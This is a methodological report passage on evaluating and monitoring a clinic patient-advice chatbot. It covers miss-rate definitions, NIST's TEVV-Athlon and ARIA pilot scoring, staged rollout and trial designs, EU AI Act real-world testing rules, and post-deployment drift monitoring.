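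The result is a TEVV-Athlon, which NIST describes as an assessment in which systems go through a set of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks. The Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* (2026) calls them "targeted measurement domains". For the clinics, an Event might be a session in which volunteers describe predetermined symptoms to the chatbot, a Tool might be the guide nurses use to score the transcripts, and a Block might be the recognition of urgent cases.

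In both frameworks, evaluators define the purpose before choosing metrics, and neither framework sets a pass mark that every system must reach. To define that purpose, CIRCLE's evaluators first consult people outside the development team, including those the system affects. NIST starts with the organisation's own objectives, although its stated aims include minimising negative impacts. A clinic network that mainly wants fewer phone calls could probably complete NIST's four stages without consulting a patient. CIRCLE has a separate stage for monitoring after release, while NIST's TEVV-Athlon ends with interpreting the results. NIST's framework covers more kinds of system, from statistical models to AI agents, and the draft includes a worked example.

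Marks, a risk consultant, considers the framework's flexibility part of its value and warns against auditing only whether an organisation completed the process. The warning is sensible, but two clinic networks could follow TEVV-Athlon faithfully with the same chatbot and produce results that nobody can compare. A standard for patient-advice chatbots would have to specify at least some of the constructs itself.

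### Outputs, changes in work and final outcomes

A construct can concern the system's output, how people work with the system, or the eventual results of that work. Schwartz and colleagues call these primary, secondary and tertiary effects. The clinic chatbot's advice is a primary effect. If nurses spent their mornings on chats instead of phone calls, that would be a secondary effect, and whether patients get treatment in time is a tertiary effect. A large improvement in the advice may produce only a small improvement in how many patients are treated in time.

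The best data on this come from programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group would contain few secret AI users. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved bundles of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and their releases by only 30%.

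Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak link" model, in which people still have to review the code and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows the effect. If *A* is the amount of code and *H* the human effort available to review it, both starting at 1, finished output is

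(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises finished output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

The study was observational, so developers may have adopted the tools just as they were becoming busier for other reasons. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues, among other checks, compared trends before adoption and found no difference, and ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI. A release is also an imperfect measure of output, because it can contain a small correction or a year's work. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly and had no data on software that companies build for internal use.

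They also looked at later steps in the process, using data from four app marketplaces. The number of new apps grew overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet, and the data can't show which. The percentages may not apply to health care. Still, in a clinic or a software firm, anyone who measures only the first step of a process is likely to overestimate the benefit if people remain the bottleneck in later steps.

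### A construct for the clinic chatbot

The clinics worry most that the chatbot will fail to send an urgent case to care. A first definition of this failure might be "a patient who needs a clinician within 24 hours finishes the conversation without clear advice to contact one in that time."

Evaluators can use four indicators: whether the chatbot asked about the warning signs for the complaint, whether it recommended contacting a clinician and gave a time limit, whether the patient pressed the nurse button or called an ambulance, and whether the clinics' records show that the patient reached someone. The second indicator gives the basic metric, the miss rate, which is the number of urgent cases without clear advice divided by all urgent cases. If 1,000 of the month's 50,000 conversations are urgent and the chatbot misses 50, the miss rate is 5%. Dividing by all conversations instead would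 give 0.1%, which a supplier might prefer to advertise.

The definition looks precise, but a drafter would have to settle several disagreements before two evaluators could get the same figure.

Doctors won't always agree on which cases are urgent. Suppose two doctors read every conversation. They agree that 800 are urgent, and the chatbot misses 20 of these. Another 400 seem urgent to only one of them, and the chatbot misses 70 of those. A third doctor decides that 200 of the 400 disputed cases are urgent, including 30 of the 70 the chatbot missed.

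| Rule for calling a case urgent | Urgent cases | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both doctors say so | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| A third doctor settles disputes | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Either doctor says so | 1,200 | 90 | 7.5% |

The chatbot is the same in every row. A threshold of 5% would mean little unless the standard also fixed the rule.

The drafter must also decide what information to judge the chatbot on. A man may write that he has indigestion and leave out the pain in his arm, much as participants in the study by Bean and colleagues left out symptoms. The chatbot did nothing wrong if doctors judge it only on what he typed, but it failed if they judge it on his actual condition, perhaps because it never asked. Judging it on his actual condition is closer to what patients care about, but requires a follow-up call or access to medical records. A workable compromise is to count a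 miss whenever a routine question would have revealed the warning sign, which requires someone to list the routine questions.

A single 24-hour limit is also too crude, because "Talk to the nurse today" is good advice for a kidney infection but dangerous for a heart attack. The standard probably needs a separate category for emergencies.

Good advice may not be enough to get patients timely care. Suppose that 150 of the 950 urgent patients who got good advice reached no clinician within 24 hours, and that 20 of the 50 who didn't get it sought care anyway. Then 180 of the 1,000, or 18%, went without timely care. I would not combine the 5% figure, which describes an output, with the 18%, which describes an outcome, because the developer can do much more about the output.

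A miss rate should always be reported with other measures, because a chatbot that told everyone to call an ambulance would have a miss rate of zero. The clinics also need the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-urgent cases that the chatbot sends to urgent care. At 10%, the 49,000 non-urgent conversations would produce 4,900 unnecessary referrals a month, about five for every urgent patient correctly advised.

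Once the rules are written, the clinics can check construct validity, which is how well the metric reflects the quality they care about. They could remove the warning-sign questions from a test copy of the chatbot, which should raise the miss rate, or change only its tone, which should leave the rate about the same. Patients whose cases it missed should also arrive at hospital sicker than similar patients who got the right advice. If none of this happens, the clinics have probably measured something else.

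### How the definition goes wrong

Schwartz and colleagues criticise evaluators for relying on convenient proxies. The clinics' website already records two: patients' ratings and the share of conversations that end without a nurse's involvement. Both could improve as the chatbot gets worse, because a patient wrongly reassured about chest pain may give it five stars and never contact a nurse. These figures can't replace the miss rate, though they can help explain changes in it.

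An average can also hide poor performance for one group, and an evaluation may leave a group out entirely. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 urgent conversations are in English and the chatbot misses 36 of them, or 4%. It misses 14 of the 100 in Spanish, or 14%. The overall figure is still 5%, and an evaluator who recruited only English speakers would report 4%. The transcripts also leave out people who don't use the chatbot but may be affected by it. Patients who phone because they can't use the website, for example, may wait longer if the chatbot's false alarms take up the nurses' time. Schwartz and colleagues suggest recruiting extra non-users and giving their responses more weight in the analysis. Recruiting more of them makes the estimates for that group more precise, but the extra weight is a judgement about whose experience should count, so evaluators should publish the unweighted figures as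 well.

The most serious mistake may be to evaluate the model alone. Suppose 90 of the 150 patients who got good advice but reached nobody had pressed the nurse button after 8 pm, when no nurse was on duty. A test of the model would count all 90 as successes, and a better model would not help any of them. The clinics could help by routing night-time chats to an out-of-hours service.

A boundary can also be too wide. If it includes everything until the patient recovers, the chatbot's score will depend on ambulance delays and hospital staffing, and neither the developer nor the clinics will know what to fix. If measurement ends at first contact with a clinician, the test still covers the nurse button and the queue but not the hospital.

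## Testing with users before full release

The clinics now know what to count, but they still have to decide who should talk to the chatbot during the test. Patients give better evidence than volunteers, who may not behave like sick people, but the failure under study may harm patients, while volunteers are safe. The designs below run roughly from least to most realistic.

The examples assume that the network's 20 clinics have not yet released the chatbot and that their patients write to nurses through a web form. The clinics expect 50,000 conversations a month once all patients have access, 1,000 of them urgent.

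### Recruited users on set tasks

In the simplest design, the clinics pay volunteers to act out written cases. If 200 volunteers take one case each and half the cases are urgent, the clinics get 100 urgent conversations in a week or two. Only 2% of real conversations are urgent, so the clinics would need about 5,000 real conversations to collect as many. Doctors write the cases and agree on the right advice beforehand, which avoids disputes afterwards about which cases were urgent.

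The main requirement is the doctors' time. The ethical limits are mild because nobody is ill, but volunteers should consent and understand that the advice isn't meant for them. The usual weakness is that acting out an illness differs from having one, as with the invented cases in the study by Bean and colleagues.

Some organisations ask their own staff to attack the system first. The *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026), from the research organisation NORC, describes how five NORC employees stress-tested a health assistant for people who care for older relatives, before any study participant used it. Five employees may quickly find a dangerous answer, but they can't estimate how often carers would receive one.

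### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) tests AI applications with scripted prompts, deliberate attacks and ordinary use. Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot, ARIA 0.1 (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). Each application was a chatbot for one or more of three scenarios, each of which stood in for a more serious risk.

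| Scenario | What the user wants | Risk it stands in for | Scripted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | To learn about a series without learning what happens later | Disclosure of private or dangerous information | 3 |
| Meal Planner | A meal that suits a diet or allergy | Worse service for some groups of people | 8 |
| Pathfinder | A travel plan | Falsehoods stated with confidence | 5 |

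*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains that NIST uses stand-ins for things it can't test directly. For example, NIST will not run evaluations with real personal data, but it can test whether a chatbot withholds facts about fictional characters. It can also reuse the same tasks for years.

Every application went through three levels of testing. In *model testing*, an engineer ran scripted prompts to confirm that the application worked as its developer claimed. In *red teaming*, people tried to break its guardrails, the rules about what it may share and must withhold. In *field testing*, people used it for their own purposes, such as planning a trip, and then answered a questionnaire. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

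Annotators then read the transcripts and answered questions about them, such as whether the application had violated a guardrail or given outdated information. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues.

### How the ARIA scores combine

NIST converts each answer to a number from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk, and combines the numbers into a risk score called the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. According to Greenberg and colleagues, NIST averages the annotators' answers into one score and the users' answers into another, except that it uses medians instead of means for field testers. Each testing level's score is the average of those two. Model testing has no users, so its score is the annotators' score. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores.

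NIST (2025) published example results for three of the applications.

| | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model testing** (annotators only) | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming: annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming: users | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| **Red teaming** | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing: annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing: users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
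| **Field testing** | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Overall** | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

For TV Spoilers, the field score is 4.29, the average of 3.58 and 5.00. It becomes the overall score because it is higher than 2.29 and 3.55. For Meal Planner, the overall score comes from model testing. NIST warns against comparing columns because each covers a different application with a different task.

Taking the highest of the three levels prevents good results in two kinds of test from offsetting a serious failure in the third. But it also lets the smallest test determine the result. If NIST had averaged the levels, Meal Planner would have scored 4.16 instead of 6.30. Using medians also affects the result. For TV Spoilers, field testers' scores on the five questions that count have a median of 5.00 but a mean of 3.33. If NIST had used the mean at this step, the overall score would have been 3.55, the level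 from red teaming.

The detailed scores support only half of the conclusion that Meal Planner did badly in the laboratory and well in the field, while TV Spoilers did the opposite.

Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for Meal Planner's gap. Users may have missed faults that annotators caught, the application may have performed poorly on isolated scripted prompts, or the prompts may not have resembled real use. The first can't be the main reason, because annotators answered the same five questions about both levels of testing, and their average on those questions fell from 6.30 in model testing to 2.84 in field testing. The script is a more likely cause. All eight prompts were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. One asked for them "the more raw, the better", and another expressed surprise at the lack of cheese, whether or not the recipe contained any.

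For TV Spoilers, the same comparison shows a rise from 2.29 to only 2.88. Most of the apparent deterioration comes from questions that NIST asked only in the field. Field testers' typical answer for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction was the midpoint of the scale, which counts as a risk of 5.00. They typically disagreed strongly that the application had revealed spoilers, which counts as zero. Annotators gave guardrail violations in the same field tests a higher risk score, 3.26. Part of the difference may be that wrongly withholding permitted information also counts as a violation, and field testers might not notice it.

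The field test usefully showed that the product was mediocre, but a reader who saw only "4.29 for risk" might think it had been leaking secrets. A drafter who wants to compare laboratory and field results should require both tests to include at least some of the same questions.

### What the pilot can't show

Because the pilot used only stand-in scenarios, it couldn't show whether an application that avoids revealing plot twists would also protect medical records. The samples were also small, with 196 annotated sessions behind the results, and Greenberg and colleagues don't yet calculate margins of error. They consider the scores better suited to describing an application than to ranking it against others.

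The annotators' judgements were also unstable. When asked whether the application had violated a guardrail, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't decide 111 times, so 29% of the clear answers were yes. In a second set of answers, which NIST labels "calibrated", 49 of 267 clear answers (18%) were yes. The two sets may cover different dialogues, so the drop doesn't directly measure disagreement, but it suggests that two teams could read similar transcripts and report quite different violation rates. The question about superfluous information produced field scores of 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for the three applications, so it did little to distinguish them.

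The field testing took place inside a test environment. NIST recruited the users and gave them an interface, and each application had to return to the same starting state for every session. Users did not have to follow through by eating the meal or catching the train. They reported in a questionnaire how likely they were to do so, which measured intentions rather than outcomes. Schwartz and colleagues describe the conditions as "quasi-real world" and leave the study of users over longer periods to future evaluations.

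NIST built the pilot to develop methods, so none of this makes it a failure. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for oversight or certification, and the pilot plan barred participants from advertising that they had taken part. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* says that NIST does not set thresholds. A standard that required a CoRIx score of, say, 3 before a product could be sold would use the index for a purpose its designers excluded.

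In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an "ARIA-style" evaluation of an AI application. The pilot depended on NIST to recruit the users, run the tests and score the results. The manual should make it easier for others to organise such an evaluation, and someone drafting a standard could refer to it for the parts a test plan needs. However, the pilot gave no evidence on whether the scores predict anything about performance in use, and the manual can't provide it.

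### Silent running

In silent running, often called shadow mode, the system receives real inputs but nobody acts on its output, and the existing process continues. This method suits systems that give one answer to one input. A hospital could run a sepsis alarm silently for three months and compare its alerts with what happened to the patients.

It suits a chatbot less well, because a chatbot's questions change what the patient writes next. The clinics could have the chatbot read finished exchanges between patients and nurses and recommend an action. But by then a nurse has already asked about warning signs such as pain in the arm, so the chatbot's recommendation may depend on information it might never have obtained itself.

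Suppose the clinics compare the chatbot with a nurse on 2,000 exchanges, and the two disagree on 48. If a doctor spends ten minutes on each disagreement, the review takes only eight hours. But it will miss every case in which the nurse and the chatbot made the same mistake, so the clinics should also send the doctor a random sample of the agreements.

Patients face little physical risk, but the clinics are using their messages for a new purpose, which raises questions of privacy and consent. If the silent chatbot recognises a heart attack that the nurse missed, someone ought to phone the patient, so the study team has to review disagreements between the chatbot and the nurse on the day they occur rather than at the end of the study.

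The usual mistake is to treat a system's agreement with staff as proof of benefit. Running the system silently, without anyone acting on its output, can show what it would have recommended, but not whether patients would have followed the advice.

### Limited release

A limited release gives the working system to a small share of users. If 5% of patients get the chatbot, the clinics can expect 2,500 conversations a month, 50 of them urgent. If the chatbot misses 5% of urgent cases, two or three patients would get bad advice each month, compared with 50 under full release.

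This is the first design in which real patients decide what to do after reading the chatbot's advice. It reveals problems that nobody thought to script, such as patients who paste in a photograph of a rash or close the window before the recommendation appears. The software costs little extra, but someone has to read the conversations, and the clinics need a way to switch the chatbot off within minutes. They should write down beforehand what would make them switch it off, because people who have spent a year on a project tend to find reasons to continue after a bad week.

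Limited releases often involve unrepresentative users. The clinics may begin with the site whose manager likes the idea, or with volunteers, who tend to be younger and more comfortable with technology. Good results from these groups may not hold for other patients. Random selection fixes this, but a month without a serious error may still be due to chance, and a limited release without a comparison group can't show whether patients would have done better with the web form.

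### Staggered introduction across sites

The clinics will probably introduce the chatbot at a few sites at a time, because they can't train everyone at once. If they choose the order of sites at random and record the same outcomes at every site, the rollout also serves as an experiment, known as a stepped-wedge design.

Suppose that 80% of urgent patients reach a clinician within 24 hours before any clinic has the chatbot. Two months after the first clinics introduce it, the figure has risen to 84% at those clinics. It has also risen to 83% at the clinics still waiting for the chatbot, perhaps because the winter flu season has ended. The best estimate of the chatbot's effect is therefore one percentage point, rather than the four that a before-and-after comparison would give.

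The main drawback of this design is that the waiting clinics have to start collecting data before any site has the chatbot, and continue for months without it. The design is easier to defend to staff and patients than one that permanently denies some of them the chatbot, but it assumes that everyone will eventually get it. The clinics must be willing to stop the rollout if the early sites do worse.

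Two common problems make the comparison unreliable. Managers move the best-prepared clinics to the front of the schedule, so the early clinics differ from the late ones, or the developer updates the model halfway through, so the last clinics receive a different chatbot from the first.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial assigns patients or whole clinics by chance to the chatbot or the web form. If enough take part, the groups should be alike in everything else, so a later difference in their health is good evidence of the chatbot's effect. This design gives stronger evidence of benefit than the others here. Researchers can run such trials in ordinary care, as a Swedish team did with AI-supported mammography.

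Trials are also slow and expensive. The clinics would need ethical approval, patients' consent, staff to trace outcomes, and preferably an independent committee that can end the trial early. Randomising patients is acceptable only while informed people are unsure which option is better. It would be hard to justify if the test with volunteers had shown that the chatbot misses heart attacks.

Participants may not cooperate with the comparison, as METR found when programmers declined to work without AI. A patient assigned to the web form can ask a commercial chatbot about the same symptoms, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

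A trial can also miss effects that spread through shared resources. If the chatbot's false alarms lengthen the nurses' queue from 20 minutes to 35, patients in both groups wait longer, so the trial shows no difference in waiting times between them. Randomising whole clinics solves this if each has its own nurses, but a trial that randomises 20 clinics is much less precise than one that randomises 20,000 patients.

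### EU rules on testing in real-world conditions

In the European Union, the choice of design depends partly on the law. Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets a provider (roughly what this report calls the developer) test certain high-risk systems on real people before putting them on the market. The Act classifies emergency patient triage as high-risk, so the clinics' chatbot could fall under these rules.

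The provider writes a testing plan that covers the objectives, method, places, population, duration and monitoring. It submits the plan to the national market surveillance authority, which has 30 days to answer. If the authority doesn't answer in that time, the test is treated as approved unless national law provides otherwise. The provider must also register the test and be established in the EU or have a legal representative there. A test may last six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority first. Any ethical review that other laws require still applies.

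Participants must give informed consent before taking part, under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*. Getting consent is straightforward with volunteers and feasible in a limited release. It is harder when a whole clinic switches to the AI system, because patients who refuse need another way to get advice.

The other route is a regulatory sandbox, a controlled programme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 58* summary describes sandboxes as open to all eligible providers, with simple procedures meant to encourage small firms. Sandboxes can include real-world testing under agreed safeguards. Processing personal data in a sandbox may not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned, a condition that the law firm WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024)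 singled out as particularly challenging. The clinics could probably study old messages under this condition, but they might not be allowed to advise the patients who wrote them.

The AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, changed some of the EU AI Act's dates. It kept the general application date of 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), and Article 60 applies from that date. FPF says each member state must have at least one working sandbox by 2 August 2027. Mondaq reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, also due to begin in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027.

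The Omnibus also widened the scope of real-world testing. Article 60 of the EU AI Act originally covered only the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III. It now also covers AI in products under one group of EU safety laws, and *Article 60a* lets member states create their own testing frameworks for products under a second group.

Under the new timetable, until December 2027 a provider of a stand-alone system can apparently release it without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, while a more cautious provider that first tests the same system under Article 60 needs approval and consent. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, may close this gap for a health chatbot.

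Article 60 regulates permission to test but barely addresses the quality of the evidence. An approved plan could still describe a limited release to the most receptive clinic, with no comparison group. A standard could fill that gap by specifying what a sound plan contains.

### A design for the clinic chatbot

The clinics should test the chatbot with volunteers and then introduce it clinic by clinic in random order, starting with two sites under close supervision.

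The volunteers' test comes first because it is the only safe way to test the chatbot on many emergencies. If a volunteer describes clear signs of a heart attack and the chatbot advises going to bed, the clinics can stop there without having harmed anyone. The test should include Spanish speakers and people writing on behalf of a relative.

For the next two months, the two randomly chosen clinics offer the chatbot to patients who consent. It would handle at most 5,000 conversations a month, about 100 of them urgent. If it misses 5% of urgent cases, it would make about five dangerous errors a month, so nurses read every transcript within the hour and phone anyone who got bad advice. At two minutes per transcript, this takes about five and a half hours of nursing time a day. The chatbot runs only from 8 am to 8 pm, because if a patient reported chest pain overnight, a nurse reading the transcript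 the next morning would be too late to help.

The evaluators should calculate the miss rate from the advice the patient saw before any nurse phoned. Otherwise the nurses' calls will make the chatbot look better than it is. They should also report how many patients declined to use the chatbot, and whether those patients were older or sicker than the rest.

If the miss rate is acceptable, the other 18 clinics join in three groups of six, two months apart. The clinics can then compare how many urgent patients reach care in time at sites with and without the chatbot. They need a night service before they extend the hours. Each site also needs its own nurses' queue during the rollout, or false alarms at the early sites will slow down the sites still waiting to join.

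A randomised trial of individual patients would be a reasonable alternative and would estimate benefit more precisely. But it would take longer to organise, and because both groups would share a queue, it would hide one of the harms the clinics most need to detect. With 20 clinics, the staggered design can detect a large change in timely care but could easily miss a change of one or two points. That is tolerable if the clinics claim only that the chatbot gives safe advice and doesn't delay care, but they or the developer would need the randomised trial to claim that it improves patients' health.

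In the EU, the two-clinic phase would fit within the six months Article 60 allows. The full rollout would take eight months including the final measurements, so the provider would have to extend the test or put the chatbot on the market before the later groups joined. The developer should not change the model during the rollout except to fix a danger. After any change, the clinics should repeat the volunteers' test and return to two supervised sites, because the earlier results came from a version that patients no longer use.

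## Monitoring a system after release

Once all 20 clinics have the chatbot, nurses can't keep reading every transcript. At two minutes each, reading 50,000 conversations a month would take almost 1,700 hours, or full-time work for about ten nurses. The clinics have to pick a few signs of trouble to watch, read a sample of conversations, and decide in advance what result would make them act.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, surveys the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release. The review began with 23 papers and grew to 87. It also drew on three online workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments and passages from the papers by kind of monitoring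 and kind of difficulty.

Rao and colleagues did not test any monitoring method, and their counts measure only how often people raised a subject. Their literature search ended in June 2025, so it misses more than a year of work on AI agents. But the survey gives drafters a common vocabulary of six categories. The signals in the last column are examples for the clinics.

| Category | What it asks | A signal for the clinic chatbot |
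|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Miss rate among urgent cases |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Share of nurse-button presses that open a chat within ten seconds |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Share of patients advised to contact the nurse who press the button |
| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Conversations in which the chatbot reveals another patient's details |
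| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant rules? | Share of transcripts deleted by the date in the privacy policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Non-urgent visits to the local emergency department |

The last signal is the hardest to interpret, because emergency visits also depend on flu, the weather and other clinics' opening hours. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues think this may mean that researchers have neglected the subject.

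### From a baseline to an alarm

The clinics first record a baseline, which is the chatbot's performance when they last examined it closely. At the first two sites, nurses found that the chatbot missed 10 of 200 urgent cases, or 5%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 2% to 9%, so the clinics should refine the baseline during the first months of full service. They also have to keep the same rule for what counts as urgent, or a change in the rule will look like a change in the chatbot's performance.

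Next they choose measures that take different amounts of time to collect. Software can count failed button presses every minute and calculate the share of each type of advice every day. The miss rate takes longer to measure because doctors have to read conversations.

With a simple random sample, the doctors would have to read about 10,000 transcripts to find 200 urgent cases. Suppose instead that an automated screen flags 3,000 conversations a month as possibly urgent, including 900 of the 1,000 urgent ones. The doctors would then find 200 urgent cases in about 670 flagged transcripts.

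Doctors must also read some of the 47,000 conversations that the screen did not flag, because the screen and the chatbot may miss the same symptoms. If they read 470, each one represents 100 conversations, and they can expect to find about one urgent case. Suppose the chatbot missed 5% of the flagged urgent cases. The estimated miss rate for the whole month is then 4.5% if the chatbot handled the urgent case among the 470 well, and 14.5% if it missed that case. A single missed case should not stop the service, but it is a good reason to read several hundred more unflagged conversations.

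The doctors' verdicts on the flagged cases can then go on a control chart, which plots each month's misses against a level set in advance. The table assumes 200 urgent cases a month and a baseline miss rate of exactly 5%.

| Alarm when misses reach | Chance of a false alarm each month | Chance of detecting a doubled miss rate in a given month |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8% | 91% |
| 17 | 2% | 79% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 53% |

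An alarm set at 15 misses would go off about once a year by chance. An alarm set at 20 would almost never do so, but could easily fail to detect a doubling of the miss rate for a month or two. The clinics can use both. At 15 misses, doctors read another 200 urgent cases within a week. At 20, the medical director stops the chatbot from recommending self-care until someone has found the cause. A very serious error, such as telling a patient with a heart attack to go to bed, should go to the medical director the same day, regardless of the total number of misses.

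A monitoring plan has to name the people who will act when a problem is found and give them the authority to do so. A clinic, for example, can switch off a feature, but perhaps only the developer can repair the model, so the contract should set a deadline for the developer to respond. Some workshop attendees said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

After any change to the model, its instructions or the website, the clinics repeat the volunteers' test, as they did during the rollout, and read extra transcripts for a few weeks. They should keep the original baseline alongside any new one. If each of five updates adds one percentage point to the miss rate and the clinics reset the baseline every time, the rate will double from 5% to 10% with little chance of triggering an alarm.

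### Drift in inputs, outputs and outcomes

Performance can also change when nobody has modified the system. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of change in the data. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer to each input stays the same, as when more elderly patients start to use the chatbot. In *label shift*, the mix of right answers changes, as when flu becomes more common in winter. In *concept drift*, the right answer to the same input changes.

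Dolin and colleagues recommend two kinds of statistical test. The first checks whether recent data differ from the baseline data. The second checks whether performance has fallen by more than a margin, τ, that the organisation chose beforehand:

*M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ,

where *M*₀ is performance at the baseline and *M*₁ is performance now. If the chatbot advised 95% of urgent cases correctly at the baseline and τ is three points, the clinics act only on good evidence that the figure is now below 92%.

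They need the second test because a change in the data is often harmless. In a flu winter, messages about fever might rise from 10% to 25% of the total, and recommendations to see a nurse might rise with them. Input and output monitors would both raise an alert, even if the chatbot handled every fever correctly. With 50,000 conversations a month, even a rise in messages about coughs from 6% to 6.5% is statistically significant.

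Concept drift can make a system more harmful without changing its inputs or outputs. Suppose a new infection makes a mild rash with fever dangerous in small children. Parents send a chatbot the same messages as last year and it gives the same advice, but more children come to harm. A monitor can detect this only by comparing the advice with what the children needed.

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, produced such a case with artificial data modelled on a survey about mental health in the technology industry. As they gradually changed the relationships between variables, a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. No input monitor gave a reliable alarm. When correct answers arrived months or years late, the monitor that relied on them never gave an alarm either. A simulation can't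 show how often this happens in practice, but it shows that the absence of an alarm from an input monitor is weak evidence of safety. The clinics should therefore check outcomes on a fixed schedule, whether or not the inputs have changed.

Averages can hide harm too, as Dolin and colleagues warn. If the miss rate among Spanish speakers doubled from 14% to 28%, the overall rate would rise only from 5% to 6.4%. Doctors would find about 13 misses in 200 urgent cases, which is below every alarm level in the table. The clinics need a separate chart for Spanish, with extra Spanish transcripts to make it informative.

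Dolin and colleagues discuss models that predict a diagnosis or a risk, and exclude language models. The tests can be applied to the chatbot only after someone has turned its conversations into data that can be compared, such as topics, types of advice or doctors' verdicts. Even the simpler systems often lack monitoring plans. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

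### Quick and slow ground truth

All outcome monitoring depends on how soon the ground truth (the correct answer or actual outcome) becomes known. Hurricane forecasting is close to ideal because forecasts can be checked within days. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (August 2026) reported that the company's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model then underwent a public test during the hurricane season.

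*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, by 6 September, DeepMind's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center. In October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore near Destin, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). Within a week, analysts had scored the competing models on the place and time of landfall. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted the time to within a few hours, three days ahead.

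Hurricane forecasts are easy to score because they name a place and a time, observers track every storm whether or not anyone trusted the forecast, and the storm doesn't change course because of what a model predicted. Even so, the evidence can be limited. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named Atlantic storms, of which only Isaias became a hurricane. Average error also doesn't measure whether a forecast stays steady from one run to the next, which matters to people planning an evacuation. According to Lowry, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors for Hurricane Lowell, but its early forecasts changed far more from run to run than the official forecast did.

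For the clinic chatbot, the truth arrives slowly and from several incomplete sources.

| Source | Typical delay | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor reads the transcript | Days | Symptoms the patient never mentioned |
| The clinics' own records | Days to weeks | Patients who went elsewhere or nowhere |
| A follow-up phone call | A week | Patients who don't answer, perhaps because they are in hospital |
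| Hospital and death records | Months | Harm that never led to a hospital visit, and any link to the advice |

Some outcomes are never observed. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) models this mathematically by giving each case a time at which its correct answer becomes known, and this time can be infinite. Only cases whose answers are already known can then be used for checking.

A chatbot's advice affects who sees a doctor, so the missing cases are unlikely to be random. In the earlier example, 800 well-advised urgent patients and 20 badly advised ones reached a clinician within a day. If the clinics' records contain only these 820, the miss rate will appear to be 2.4% instead of 5%. More records of the same kind won't correct this. The clinics have to phone a random sample of the patients whom the chatbot told to stay at home, and try hard to trace those who don't answer.

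### Automated reviewers

A language model can read all 50,000 transcripts overnight, so many organisations will want to use one instead of doctors to review them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, finds moderate to strong agreement between language models and human experts in many settings. But reliability varies widely with the task, the scoring guide and the model, and the paper concludes that language models should complement experts, not replace them.

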